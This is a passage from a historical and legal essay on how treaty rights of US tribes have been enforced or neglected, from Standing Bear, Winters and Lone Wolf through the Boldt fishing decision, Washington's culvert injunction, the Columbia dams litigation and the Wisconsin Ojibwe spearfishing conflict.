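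Officials continued to keep the ruling narrow. In 1886 Commissioner J. D. C. Atkins advised the interior secretary not to apply the Standing Bear principles to "roving bands", whom he called wards of the government and "utterly ignorant and devoid of reason". His letter appears in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Discussions of Habeas Corpus in the Annual Reports of the Commissioner*. Atkins thought the government should act in these people's interest as it saw fit, and he did not claim that a court had limited Dundy's reasoning. Habeas corpus would have let a court review the government's judgment.

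### Fort Belknap's water

Standing Bear's group needed the army to release them once, which took a day, but the people of the Fort Belknap reservation in northern Montana needed water every summer. The Gros Ventre and Assiniboine had kept this land in an 1888 agreement that opened a much larger territory to settlement. The land was too dry to farm without irrigation from the Milk River, which settlers dammed upstream. During a drought in 1905, hardly any water reached the reservation.

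The United States sued the settlers. In *Winters v. The United States* (1908), the US Supreme Court upheld an injunction that stopped them from interfering with 5,000 miner's inches of the river's flow, about 125 cubic feet a second. The 1888 agreement did not mention irrigation water, but the justices reasoned that the tribes would hardly have given up most of their land to farm the remainder and also given up the water they needed to do so. They therefore held that the agreement had reserved enough water for farming, and that Montana's statehood in 1889 had not ended the right.

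This was a very strong right in the American West, where the first person to use a stream generally has first claim on it in a dry year. A tribe's claim dates from the creation of its reservation or earlier, so it outranks most settlers' claims, and the tribe does not lose it by leaving the water unused. But to irrigate its land, a tribe also needed dams, canals and pumps, and in the early twentieth century these mostly came from the federal government.

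The government was spending its irrigation money elsewhere. Its Reclamation Service, founded in 1902 to irrigate the West, built the Milk River Project for settlers on the river in the lawsuit. In 1973 the National Water Commission, which Congress had set up to review federal policy, reported that the Interior Department had encouraged or gone along with large projects on streams that ran through or beside reservations, even though it was supposed to protect the tribes. With few exceptions, the planners had not tried to work out how much of the water belonged to the tribes. The commission called the failure to protect that water "one of the sorrier chapters" in the government's treatment of Indians.

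None of this violated the *Winters* injunction, which bound the Milk River settlers and did not order the Interior Department to build anything. The delay also made the right harder to use later, because farms and towns had come to depend on the water and would fight to keep it. Since 1978 Congress has approved more than thirty settlements in which tribes typically give up part of their claim in return for a definite amount of water and money for pipes and canals. Fort Belknap and Montana agreed on the size of the reservation's share in 2001, but at the end of 2024, nearly 117 years after *Winters*, Congress had still not approved the deal.

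The federal government has argued in court for some tribes' water rights but not others'. In *Arizona v. California*, a dispute over the lower Colorado River, its lawyers claimed water for five reservations, and in 1963 the Supreme Court awarded those reservations about 900,000 acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre a foot deep.) The lawyers did not claim water from the main river for the Navajo, whose reservation lies beside it further upstream. When the Navajo asked to join the case, the government opposed the request and the Court denied it.

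The Navajo sued the federal government, arguing that their 1868 treaty required it to assess how much water they needed and plan how to supply it. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that the treaty had reserved the water necessary for the reservation. But he found that it did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure that water, such as assessing needs or building pipelines, and left those decisions to Congress and the president.

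Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the majority had answered a bigger question than the tribe had asked. He wrote that the Navajo mainly wanted the government to identify the water rights it already held in trust for them, as any trustee of someone else's property must. He cited estimates that people on the reservation use about seven gallons a day each for all their household needs, and that in some areas as many as 91 per cent of households lack access to water. These figures measure physical access to water rather than legal rights to it, and a court could not have provided that access. But an order to identify the rights would have cost little, and a tribe has trouble bargaining over water, or asking Congress for a pipeline, before anyone has established how much it owns.

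### Lone Wolf and the power to break a treaty

Congress can abolish a right as well as leave it unfunded. The Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache had a reservation in what is now south-western Oklahoma under the 1867 Treaty of Medicine Lodge. The treaty made any sale of the land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners gathered signatures for a sale, and many of the signers soon protested that interpreters had deceived them. The interior secretary, Ethan Hitchcock, told the Senate in 1900 that the signatures fell short of three-quarters. Congress enacted a revised version of the sale anyway, without asking the tribes to approve the changes.

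Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued Hitchcock to stop the sale, and lost in the Supreme Court in January 1903. Justice Edward White held that Congress had always had plenary power to override tribal treaties, and that courts could not control how Congress used this power because it was political. The Court had to presume that Congress had acted in good faith and would not look into the claims of fraud.

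After *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, courts could protect a tribe's treaty only until Congress voted to override it. Marshall could set a treaty above Georgia's laws, but when a treaty conflicts with an act of Congress, courts apply whichever is later. Courts have since softened the rule by requiring clear evidence that Congress meant to end a treaty right.

By the time White ruled, the government had already given out the land. In the summer of 1901 it had opened more than two million acres of the reservation and held a lottery for homesteads, much as Georgia had done with Cherokee land. Enforcing a ruling for Lone Wolf would have meant evicting thousands of settlers who held federal titles.

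### The Black Hills

The same 1868 treaty that cost the Ponca their reservation guaranteed the Sioux a much larger one, which included the Black Hills in what is now South Dakota. It too required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men for any sale. An army expedition reported gold in the hills in 1874. Soldiers at first turned prospectors back, but in late 1875 President Ulysses Grant decided that the army would no longer keep them out. The Sioux depended on government food, which Congress then cut off until they gave up the hills. Federal commissioners got signatures from about a tenth of the men, and in 1877 Congress took the land by statute.

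The Sioux could not sue the United States without its consent, which Congress did not give until 1920. They filed suit in 1923 and lost in 1942. They tried again before the Indian Claims Commission, a tribunal that Congress created in 1946 to settle old grievances with money. In 1978 Congress passed a law to keep the 1942 defeat from blocking the claim. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, said of the affair that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found. It valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877 and added simple interest at five per cent a year, for a total of about $105 million.

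The Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980) by eight votes to one. Justice Harry Blackmun rejected the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf*. He wrote that a court had to check whether Congress had tried to give the Sioux full value for their land or had just taken it, in which case the Constitution required compensation. The ruling limited Congress's plenary power by requiring payment for such takings where a treaty had recognised a tribe's land, but Congress could still take the land.

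The Sioux tribes refused the money, because they wanted the hills and feared that taking payment would amount to selling them. No court had offered the land, because Congress had consented only to claims for money. Federal courts dismissed a separate Oglala Sioux suit for the hills on the same ground. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return about 1.3 million acres of federal land there. It would have left private property alone, so the government could have carried it out without evicting anyone, but it never came to a vote.

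The award has stayed in a government account and grown. PBS NewsHour put it at $1.3 billion in 2011, and later press estimates reach about $2 billion. Some Sioux reservations are among the poorest places in the country, and not everyone there agrees with refusing the money. A group of tribal members sued unsuccessfully in 2009 to have it distributed.

The government paid, as the judgment required. The executive had made its decisive choice in 1875, when Grant stopped protecting the boundary. At that time the Sioux had no way to get a court to order the troops back.

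### When the government sued for the tribe

In *United States v. Winans* (1905) the federal government sued to protect a treaty right and won. The Yakama (Yakima in older documents) had given up most of their land along the Columbia River in an 1855 treaty, but had kept the right to fish at their usual places in common with settlers. The Winans brothers bought land at one of these places and installed fish wheels, water-driven machines that scoop up large numbers of salmon. They had federal title to the bank and state licences for the wheels, and shut the Yakama out.

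McKenna (1905), in *United States v. Winans*, held that the Winans brothers' title and licences were both subject to the treaty. He reasoned that the Yakama had granted land to the United States and kept whatever they had not granted, including the right to fish. Anyone who later bought the riverbank had to respect that right, and Washington's statehood did not cancel it. McKenna did not ban the fish wheels, but he left room for reasonable regulations that would secure the Yakama their share.

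Having the government as plaintiff solved several of the problems that had defeated the Cherokee. The Yakama did not have to persuade the justices that a tribe could sue, or find and pay a lawyer, as the Cherokee had with William Wirt. The marshals who would enforce an injunction belonged to the same executive that had asked for it. The government also asked for little, only that two landowners let people cross a riverbank and fish. It did not have to build anything or confront a governor, although Washington State later resisted the treaty, and tribes built on *Winans* when they fought the state.

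Federal sponsorship of a lawsuit did not guarantee much by itself. The government also sued and won in *Winters* three years later, but then spent its money on other people's canals. It seems to have protected the tribe reliably when that meant restraining a few private citizens, but poorly when it meant paying for construction or giving up federal plans.

In the 1950s the Army Corps of Engineers built The Dalles Dam on the Columbia River, a few miles below Celilo Falls, where Native people had fished for thousands of years. The reservoir covered the falls in March 1957. The government paid the Yakama and other tribes with fishing rights there about $27 million for the loss.

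## From 1974: federal enforcement of treaty fishing in Washington State

In 1854 and 1855 Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties in which the tribes of the region gave up most of their land. They kept the "right of taking fish, at all usual and accustomed grounds and stations", to use "in common with all citizens of the Territory". The treaties did not define "in common with", and Stevens's interpreter worked in Chinook jargon, a trading vocabulary of about 300 words that lacked equivalents for many treaty terms. This hardly mattered at the time, when both sides thought the salmon would never run out. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1979 review of the history, Indians made up about three-quarters of the territory's roughly 10,000 inhabitants and caught most of the fish that the settlers ate.

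Large canneries arrived in the 1890s, and the state began to regulate a shrinking catch. The rules favoured non-Indian fishers, according to a 1981 report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding body. Washington banned commercial net fishing for salmon in rivers, where many tribes fished, and left salt water to motor boats that few Indians could afford. In 1925 it classed steelhead, a sea-going trout, as a game fish, which made it a crime to net or sell one. The state's supreme court held in 1916 that the treaties gave Indians no greater rights off their reservations than anyone else had, despite the *Winans* decision eleven years earlier. Federal lawyers defended some of the Indians the state prosecuted, but did not appeal against the 1916 rulings because they thought an appeal would fail. In the commission's view, the treaty right was meaningless for the next 26 years.

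### Why the United States sued the states

By the 1960s salmon were scarcer, and Oregon and Washington were arresting many tribal fishers. Some fished in protest at "fish-ins" that drew celebrities such as Marlon Brando. In 1966 the Justice Department authorised its lawyers to defend tribal fishers. Blumm and Baermann's *The Belloni Decision and Its Legacy* credits two federal lawyers in the region, George Dysart and Sidney Lezak, with seeing that defending individual fishers would never be enough. Each prosecution concerned one person's fishing on one day, and state judges decided most of them. Dysart and Lezak wanted one federal lawsuit covering the whole fishery.

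The federal government was also the best plaintiff for such a suit. In 1968 fourteen Yakama fishers, including Richard Sohappy and his uncle David, sued Oregon's fish and game officials in federal court. They could not sue Oregon itself, because states are immune from most suits by private people. The United States can sue a state, and it sued Oregon that September.

Judge Robert Belloni heard the two cases together. Oregon claimed that it could regulate tribal fishers exactly as it regulated everyone else. In his 1969 ruling, Belloni wrote that this would seem reasonable only if one ignored "all history, anthropology, biology, prior case law" and the parties' intentions. Ocean and lower-river fleets reached the salmon before the tribes, who fished well upstream, and the state then imposed most of its conservation closures on the tribes' stretch of the river. Belloni ordered Oregon to manage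 the tribal fishery separately, give the tribes a meaningful part in setting the rules, and let enough fish through for them to catch "a fair share".

Belloni did not say how large a fair share was. The parties kept returning to court over it, and he eventually told them to negotiate a plan. Their negotiations had mixed success for decades, but two successive ten-year plans have governed the Columbia River harvest since 2008.

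### Half of which fish

In 1970 the United States sued Washington State on behalf of seven tribes, and other tribes joined. Everyone except the state's Department of Game agreed that the treaties entitled the tribes to a portion of the fish, but disagreed about how much. The tribes asked for as much as they needed. Federal lawyers proposed half the catch or the tribes' needs, whichever was less, and the state's Department of Fisheries, which managed salmon, eventually offered a third. The Department of Game, which managed steelhead for sport anglers, argued that the treaties guaranteed only access to the fishing places, where Indians could compete with everyone else.

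On 12 February 1974, Judge George Boldt ruled that "in common with" meant "sharing equally", relying on dictionaries and on what the words implied in the treaties. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Federal-State Friction Building Over Indian Fishing Rights in Washington* (1978), he privately thought the state had no power to regulate treaty fishing off the reservations, but he followed Supreme Court precedent that allowed it to do so for conservation. He ordered the state to write rules that would give each side the opportunity to take half of the harvestable fish.

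"Harvestable" excludes the fish that must survive to spawn. Suppose 100,000 coho salmon are returning to a river and 40,000 must reach the spawning grounds to sustain the run. The other 60,000 are harvestable, and tribal and non-tribal fishers may take 30,000 each. If non-tribal boats have already caught 25,000 at sea, non-tribal fishers may take only 5,000 more, and the state must close their season early enough to leave 30,000 for the tribes.

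Boldt's technical adviser, the fisheries scientist Richard Whitney, found that the lawyers in his courtroom had not grasped this arithmetic. In an interview published in shortened form in *The Boldt Decision* (Winkel 2010), he recalled tribal lawyers questioning a state official, without success, about whether the tribes had received their half of the coho. Whitney told them to ask how many fish were entering Puget Sound, how many the non-tribal fleet had already caught and how many had to spawn. No lawyer wanted to ask. The tribes' lawyers feared displeasing their clients, the federal lawyer did not want to offend the tribes, and the state's representative also declined, so Whitney questioned the official himself. The numbers showed that enough fish remained for the tribes to take their share. Whitney thought Boldt's great step was to name a percentage, because a share without one was meaningless.

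### The state's courts void its compliance

A federal appeals court upheld Boldt's ruling in 1975, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. The Department of Fisheries then issued rules to carry out the ruling. Commercial fishing groups sued the department in state court, and in 1977 the Washington Supreme Court decided three of these cases in their favour. It held that the department had authority only to conserve fish and could not divide them between groups of people. It also held that reserving so many fish for a small minority denied other citizens the equal protection of the laws. The second holding was hard to reconcile with the court's decision a few years earlier to uphold a 45 per cent tribal share of the steelhead in one river.

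The department could no longer obey one court without disobeying the other. Boldt ordered a state judge not to enforce an order against the new rules, and the two courts kept issuing injunctions against each other's orders. Two dissenting state justices, Robert Utter and Charles Horowitz, had warned that federal authorities would take over if the state claimed it had no power to act. The Department of Game had no conflicting orders to cite, and the U.S. Supreme Court later found that the department "simply refused to comply".

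With no effective state rules, many non-tribal fishers ignored the allocation. *Politicizing Our Waters* (Slaney 2019) describes protesters hanging Boldt in effigy and vandals damaging Indian fishing gear. On 12 September 1977 John Cunningham, a Washington congressman, introduced the Native Americans Equal Opportunity Act, a bill to abrogate every treaty between the United States and an Indian tribe. Congress could have used its plenary power to end the fishing right this way, but it did not pass the bill.

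State leaders expressed similar resentment more politely. A University of Washington account of civil rights hearings in Seattle that October quotes Slade Gorton, the state's attorney general, objecting to the "supercitizenship rights" of Indians. Mel Tonasket, of the Colville tribal council, answered that he doubted Gorton would trade places with a supercitizen on the Colville reservation who lived in substandard housing on $2,000 a year.

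### Boldt takes over the fishery

Boldt had begun to bypass the state that summer. On 10 August 1977, with the help of a special master (a court-appointed expert on technical questions), he set his own quotas for the main fishing grounds and commercial species and forbade the Department of Fisheries to enforce any conflicting rule. The same day he directed the National Marine Fisheries Service, a federal agency, to patrol the state's waters and report violations to him daily.

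The patrols could find violators, but Boldt could do little to punish them. A court order normally binds only the parties to a lawsuit and those acting with them. The fishing associations had filed briefs without becoming parties, and few of their thousands of members had any formal connection with the case. A gillnetter who ignored the quotas was therefore probably not in contempt of court. State police could not charge him under state law either, because the state had no fishing rules in effect.

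On 27 September Boldt ordered everyone engaged in commercial fishing in Washington to obey his plan. He had a copy delivered personally to each licensed fisher, so that nobody could claim ignorance of it. The season's openings and closings could change quickly, so he also made the state run a free 24-hour telephone hotline that told callers where and when they could fish. Callers could also report violations, and Boldt received transcripts every day. Anyone state or federal officers caught breaking the plan would be summoned to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt.

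The fishing groups appealed, but the appeals court upheld Boldt's orders in April 1978, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Puget Sound Gillnetters Association v. United States District Court* (1978). The court reasoned that an order against the state could also bind citizens because their fishing rights came from the state.

This enforcement did not immediately give the tribes their fish. Boldt's orders established who was in charge, but they came too late to save much of the 1977 season. At the end of that year, salmon numbers in many formerly good places were far below what the runs needed, and the tribes had caught less than they could have expected under two years of sound management. The *Environmental Law Reporter* blamed the state's earlier refusal to manage the fishery, as well as illegal fishing by both commercial and treaty fishers.

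### The Supreme Court backs direct control

The U.S. Supreme Court had once declined to hear the dispute, but took it up after what it called "widespread defiance" of Boldt's orders. On 2 July 1979 it decided *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association*. Six of the nine justices agreed with Boldt that the treaties reserved a share of each run of fish. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, thought the tribes would never have accepted a mere chance to compete with thousands of settlers for fish they depended on.

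Stevens changed the tribes' share in two ways. Boldt had not counted fish that Indians caught on their reservations or for ceremonies and their own food toward the tribes' half. In the coho example, if they caught 6,000 such fish, Boldt would have split the remaining 54,000 equally, giving the tribes 33,000 in all. Stevens counted every fish, which limited the tribes to 30,000. He also made half the maximum and said the tribes were entitled only to what they needed for "a moderate living". A court could therefore reduce the share of a tribe that had dwindled to a few members or found another livelihood.

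The ruling on enforcement was even more useful to the tribes. Washington argued that Boldt had no right to run its fishery. The fishing associations made the same argument and added that he could not make state agencies do what state law forbade. Stevens called it absurd to argue both, since nobody could then have enforced the treaty against the fleet. He doubted that a federal court could make state agencies issue regulations with the force of state law, but held that this did not matter because the court could supervise the fishery itself and call on federal officers to help.

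In footnote 32, Stevens considered the order against people who had never been parties to the case. He wrote that state officials had been unwilling or unable to control non-treaty fishers, so Boldt had been forced to enjoin the fishers so that federal officers could stop them through contempt. Stevens thought the associations and their members were "probably" subject to such an order, under a rule that lets courts restrain outsiders who interfere with orders establishing public rights. This was not a firm holding, but it left fishers little hope of escaping contempt by arguing that they had never been sued.

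By this time the state had promised in Gorton's brief, quoted in footnote 35, "Whatever the decision of this Court, the state will implement it." Stevens noted that Gorton had made no equally firm promise for the Department of Game, which had the worse record. The pledge also could not bind the state's courts or legislature, so Stevens spelled out what Boldt's court could do if Washington broke it. In footnote 36 he quoted the appeals court, which wrote that, apart from some desegregation cases, Boldt had faced "the most concerted official and private efforts" to frustrate a federal decree that century.

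Gorton's promise suggests that Washington had been waiting for a final ruling from the Supreme Court, and that the ruling may have influenced officials more than the patrols did. But the patrols had already made resistance less useful to them. By 1979 the state could either manage its fishery under the treaty or leave that to federal agents.

### What the federal government and the tribes each supplied

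By commonly cited figures, the tribes' share of the western Washington catch rose from 5 per cent or less before Boldt's ruling to close to half by the mid-1980s. The Cherokee had also won in the Supreme Court against a defiant state, but the fishing tribes had two advantages over them. Boldt kept the case open and could answer each act of resistance within days or weeks, whereas Worcester's lawyers had to wait ten months for the justices to sit again. The federal government, which had refused to help the Cherokee, was also the plaintiff in the fishing case.

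The federal government could sue the state directly, pay for years of litigation, and supply the boats and officers that courts lack. In a partial dissent in 1979, Justice Lewis Powell described US marshals boarding fishing boats to look for violations. He quoted a brief in which the government's lawyers complained that the work had diverted the marshals, the Coast Guard and two federal wildlife and fisheries agencies from their regular duties, and had reduced fisheries services in the rest of the country. Federal officials did this for a few thousand Indian fishers against the wishes of the state's leaders, but Boldt's ruling did not guarantee that a later administration would do the same. Even in January 1978, during the worst of the resistance, a federal task force recommended terms for a negotiated settlement.

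The tribes took over work that the state had done badly or refused to do. Boldt let them divide their half among themselves and recognised their authority to manage fishing in their traditional areas. At the 1977 hearings Joe DeLaCruz, president of the Quinault Indian Nation, said the nation had asked for half a million dollars to help enforce its fishing rights alongside the state. Twenty tribes now belong to the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, which monitors salmon and the condition of their rivers. This monitoring makes the tribes' share easier to protect, because they no longer have to get their numbers from a state official on the witness stand, as their lawyers did in the case Whitney described.

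### Whether the split is fair

Powell and two other justices thought the treaties guaranteed Indians access to their fishing places but no particular quantity of fish. The same treaties gave them an exclusive right to fish on their reservations, and Powell asked why they would have needed it if they owned half the run wherever anyone caught it. He predicted a windfall for tribal fishers, who would have a large part of the market to themselves while others waited in port. Peter Knutson made a related criticism in a 1987 article for Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous rights. He wrote that Washington had managed salmon as the common property of its citizens since statehood, and that Boldt had divided the salmon into one fishery for all citizens and another for treaty tribes.

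The usual answer is that the state never had the right to distribute the tribes' share. The Court had held in *Winans* that the tribes kept the right to fish when they gave up the land. The United States paid the tribes $207,500 for millions of acres that went to settlers, and Stevens pointed out that the settlers' right to fish at these places came from the same treaties. On this view, the ruling enforced a contract between governments rather than giving Indians a benefit because of their race, and an Indian whose tribe had not signed a treaty had no share to claim. Fay Cohen and Vivian Bowden, replying to Knutson in Cultural Survival, described the decision as restoring a fair share that the tribes had lost.

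It was clearer that the tribes had a right to the fish than who should bear the burden of restoring it. Cultural Survival's *Justifying Injustice*, a rejoinder to Cohen and Bowden, accepted that the tribes had endured a century of discriminatory state policies, but questioned whether law and tradition could morally justify the result. Powell had raised the most practical version of this objection. He wrote that non-Indians far outnumbered Indians and that commercial fishers were only a fraction of those who had benefited from that imbalance, so they should not bear the whole burden of making up for it. He thought Congress should help the tribes instead, for example by paying for modern boats. This is a good argument for compensating the fishers, but not for withholding the fish, since Congress had had more than a century to find another remedy.

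### Half of a smaller run

A fixed percentage does not protect the tribes if there are fewer fish. Suppose that the run of 100,000 coho falls by half. The river still needs 40,000 spawners, so only 10,000 fish are harvestable, and the tribes' half goes from 30,000 to 5,000, a fall of five-sixths.

Salmon need to reach clean, cool streams to spawn, and many of these streams pass under Washington's highways through pipes called culverts. A culvert that is too steep or too narrow, or that ends above the stream, can stop fish from swimming up. According to a Washington State Legislature summary of the case, 21 tribes asked the federal court in 2001 to rule that the state's own culverts violated the treaties. The tribes won, and in March 2013 Judge Ricardo Martinez issued a permanent injunction covering about 1,000 culverts. He gave the state's parks, wildlife and natural resources agencies until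 October 2016 to fix theirs. The Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT), which had most of the culverts, got until March 2030 for those that blocked at least 200 metres of upstream habitat. It had to reopen 90 per cent of that habitat by then, according to The Daily World's *Costly salmon recovery effort heads toward mediation*.

The state appealed to the US Supreme Court, which split four to four in June 2018. Anthony Kennedy, who had sat on the appeals court that upheld Boldt's orders in 1978, took no part. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place without creating a precedent for other states, so Martinez's order stood.

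Unlike the gillnetters in 1977, Washington did not openly defy this order, but for years its legislature provided too little money to carry it out. Patrol boats and contempt summonses would have been of little use, because complying meant rebuilding highways. WSDOT usually replaces a culvert with a bridge and recreates the streambed underneath. *Removing Washington salmon barriers surges to $1M a day* (2024), a newspaper investigation, put the cost of the programme at up to $7.8 billion, twice the earlier estimate. Late in 2024 WSDOT concluded that it could not meet the 2030 deadline and asked for $5 billion beyond the nearly $4 billion it already had. Marko Liias, who chairs the state senate's transportation committee, told The Spokesman-Review that the state would have to meet the commitment and that the question was "How quickly?" According to The Seattle Times' *WA lawmakers approve $1.1B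 for salmon habitat restoration* (2025), legislators approved about a fifth of the extra money, bringing the total to $5.2 billion. The state and the tribes were then preparing for mediation over the schedule.

WSDOT (2025) reported that by 1 June 2025 it had fixed 176 of the culverts under the injunction and improved access to about 655 miles of potential habitat. Skagit Council of Governments (2026), a regional planning body, counted 974 culverts under the order that month, 774 of them with the most habitat to gain. The order measures progress by habitat, and the state is further along by that measure than by number of culverts because some culverts block much more habitat than others. But most of the time allowed for the work had passed, and WSDOT's *Reporting on federal grants received for fish passage barrier projects* (2025) noted that none of its further barrier projects had won an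 award from the Federal Highway Administration since the summer of 2023. The injunction still affects how the state government acts. In a permit dispute with a county, WSDOT (2026) maintained that it was legally obliged to finish the project by 2030.

Critics doubt that the money is helping enough fish. Martinez could give orders only to the state, but many culverts belong to others. HeraldNet's *Tribes* (2025) reports that the newspaper investigation found that for every barrier WSDOT fixed, nine others upstream and two downstream partly or wholly blocked fish. The Tulalip Tribes answered that the state was removing the largest and most expensive obstacles, which made smaller local projects worthwhile. WSDOT's *Federal court injunction for fish passage* says that surveyors have found fish spawning above more than half of the recent projects, and that a record run of chum salmon followed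 the one at Chico Creek. These observations show that fish use many of the reopened streams, but not whether the region has more salmon as a result.

The Daily World's *Habitat loss is eroding tribal sovereignty* (2026) reported the fisheries commission's finding that stocks of Chinook, the largest salmon, kept falling even though tribes had cut their catch by at least 60 per cent since the 1980s. The commission said people were destroying habitat faster than anyone could restore it. It counted more than 15,500 private and public culverts restricting fish passage in the tribes' fishing areas. It also blamed logging, water shortages and sea walls, and state and local regulators had approved hundreds of those walls.

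### The federal government as defendant

Federal dams on the Columbia River and its main tributary, the Snake, are some of the largest obstacles to salmon there. They kill many young fish on their way to the sea. In 2001 conservation groups sued over the dams, and Oregon and several tribes later supported the suit. It is based largely on the Endangered Species Act, a 1973 law protecting threatened animals and their habitats, and is separate from the case Belloni decided about sharing the catch.

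In 2023 the Biden administration settled with Oregon, Washington, the National Wildlife Federation and the four tribes from Belloni's case: the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Warm Springs. Under the Resilient Columbia Basin Agreement, federal agencies promised immediate measures to protect salmon and $1 billion over a decade for salmon restoration and tribal clean energy projects. In return, the plaintiffs paused the lawsuit. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in June 2025. According to Missoula Current's *States, tribes get partial victory in Columbia basin salmon battle*, his order was titled "Stopping Radical Environmentalism to Generate Power for the Columbia River Basin".

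The plaintiffs went back to court, where Judge Michael Simon let the case resume in September. On 25 February 2026 he ordered the agencies to send more water over the dams instead of through the turbines, for up to 24 hours a day during the months when young salmon migrate. KLCC's *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon* (2026) reported that the order largely restored protections from the cancelled agreement. AP's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake river dam operations* (2026) called the changes narrow, because Simon kept the reservoirs at their 2025 levels and the flow over the dams close to what it had been. Both descriptions are fair, since the agreement had shaped how the agencies ran the dams before Trump left it. But Simon's order is temporary, covers only dam operations, and did not restore the $1 billion.

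Simon criticised a "disappointing history of government avoidance and manipulation" in a case that had dragged on for decades. Boldt had sent federal boats to patrol Puget Sound, but Simon could not send them to run the dams if the agencies resisted his order, because the dams' operators already work for the federal government. Tribes in western Washington now face the federal government in court too. OPB's *Washington tribes sue to save endangered species habitats nationwide* (2026) reported that the Swinomish and the Squaxin Island Tribe sued in July 2026 over the Trump administration's new interpretation of the Endangered Species Act. They filed in federal court in Seattle, in the same district where the United States had sued Washington on the tribes' behalf in 1970.

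## 1983 to 1991: policing treaty fishing in Wisconsin

While Boldt was enforcing treaty fishing in Washington, the Ojibwe of northern Wisconsin (usually called the Chippewa in court records) were suing their state over a similar promise. They won, and Wisconsin's government, unlike Georgia's, did not defy the court. Private crowds were the main obstruction, and the police who had to hold them back worked for the state that had lost the case.

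### The Voigt ruling and the size of the catch

The Ojibwe gave up most of northern Wisconsin in treaties of 1837 and 1842 but kept the right to hunt, fish and gather there. The state's supreme court ruled in 1908 that these rights no longer existed, and for decades wardens arrested Ojibwe who fished outside their reservations. In 1974 wardens arrested Fred and Mike Tribble, two brothers from the Lac Courte Oreilles band who had crossed the reservation boundary with a fishing spear to test the law. The band sued the state, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruled in *Lac Courte Oreilles Band v. Voigt* that the treaty rights had survived. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

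The United States had made the treaties but was not a party to the case. Wisconsin's attorney general, Donald Hanaway, complained about this at a 1989 forum, saying that federal courts were interpreting federal treaties while the federal government did nothing to help enforce them. *Discrimination Against Chippewa Indians in Northern Wisconsin* (1989), by the Wisconsin Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, summarises the forum.

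Judge Barbara Crabb spent years working out what the treaty rights allowed. The Ojibwe could spear and net fish, which state law forbade almost everyone else to do on inland lakes, and they could regulate their own members if their rules protected fish stocks. In 1989 she let them take all the fish that biologists considered safe to catch, but a year later she limited them to half, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. *Lac Courte Oreilles Band of Lake Superior Chippewa Indians v. State* (Crabb, 1990) also divided deer and other game equally within each hunting area.

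The safe catch was small. *After the Storm* (Loew and Thannum, 2011) gives the example of a lake with an estimated 2,000 walleye, the fish at the centre of the dispute. Because the estimate might be out of date, managers used only 35 per cent of it, or 700 fish, and set the safe catch at 35 per cent of those, or 245. The tribes generally set their own quota at 60 per cent or less of the safe catch, or at most 147 fish.

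The state cut anglers' usual daily limit of five walleye to one or two on many of the lakes that the Ojibwe planned to spear, and resort owners reported cancelled bookings. Thomas Stecker, who owned a resort in St. Germain, told the forum that his spring business had halved in four years, but he attributed only part of the fall to treaty fishing. A state study had found tourism in serious decline by 1981, before the *Voigt* ruling. According to Loew and Thannum, state biologists told local leaders in 1988 that the limit would have to drop to two whether or not anyone speared.

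### At the boat landings

Walleye spawn in shallow water just after the ice melts. Ojibwe spearers go out at night, standing in the front of small boats and wearing headlamps. They have to launch from public landings, some of which are little more than gaps in the trees, and a large wake can throw them into near-freezing water.

The Chippewa met little opposition when they began off-reservation spearing in 1985, but by 1987 the police were struggling to control demonstrations. That spring, *Wisconsin Indian spearfishing ends with protest* (Meumann, 1987) reported that police blockades had at first kept most non-Indians away from Butternut Lake. The crowds grew after opponents founded Stop Treaty Abuse (STA) in 1988. People could learn which landing to go to each night by telephoning the Minocqua pizza restaurant where STA's spokesman, Dean Crist, worked. In *Lac du Flambeau Indians v. Stop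 Treaty Abuse* (1994), Judge Crabb found that STA drew 1,000 to 3,000 protesters to some landings in 1989 and 1990.

Local police asked the state for help, and officials from about eighteen counties and several state agencies drew up a plan without any Ojibwe representatives. Under this plan, according to *Lac Du Flambeau Band v. Stop Treaty Abuse-Wisconsin, Inc* (Crabb, 1991), the tribes told a command post by noon each day which lakes they would spear, and officers then put up lights and snow fences at those landings. County sheriffs were in charge on land, with reinforcements from other counties, and state conservation wardens patrolled the water. In 1989 and 1990 the state assigned one warden boat to every spearing boat. The state moved 90 per cent of its 173 wardens north for the opening of the 1989 angling season, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). In one month it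 paid local forces more than $1.7 million for their help.

The protection let the spearers keep fishing, but protesters still attacked them. They threw stones, shone lights in spearers' eyes and surrounded launching areas with motorboats. At Butternut Lake someone hit a spearer, Robert Chapman, with a pellet gun. On Plum Lake the wakes from about fourteen motorboats threw a spearer's wife from her seat and injured her back. Even so, Crabb found in 1991 that nobody had suffered a serious injury at the landings. She also found that Tom Maulson, one of the best-known spearers, had got onto the water every night he had a permit, after waiting up to 45 minutes to launch. Another spearer, David Peterson, avoided lakes where he expected to meet Crist's ally Brian Crist, and thought he had caught about 200 fewer fish as a result.

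Treaty supporters thought the police could have done much more. Grossman (1990), in *A Fight for Treaty Rights*, wrote that officers often left the Ojibwe and their supporters "completely unprotected" at the landings and on the way there. He reported that protesters' cars had run a van carrying spearers into a ditch, and that police often put the spearers' families on the same side of the fence as the protesters. State officials did not deny putting families there, but argued that a separate area would give stone-throwers a target. Officers also let insults, whistles and minor shoving pass because they feared that arrests would inflame the crowd.

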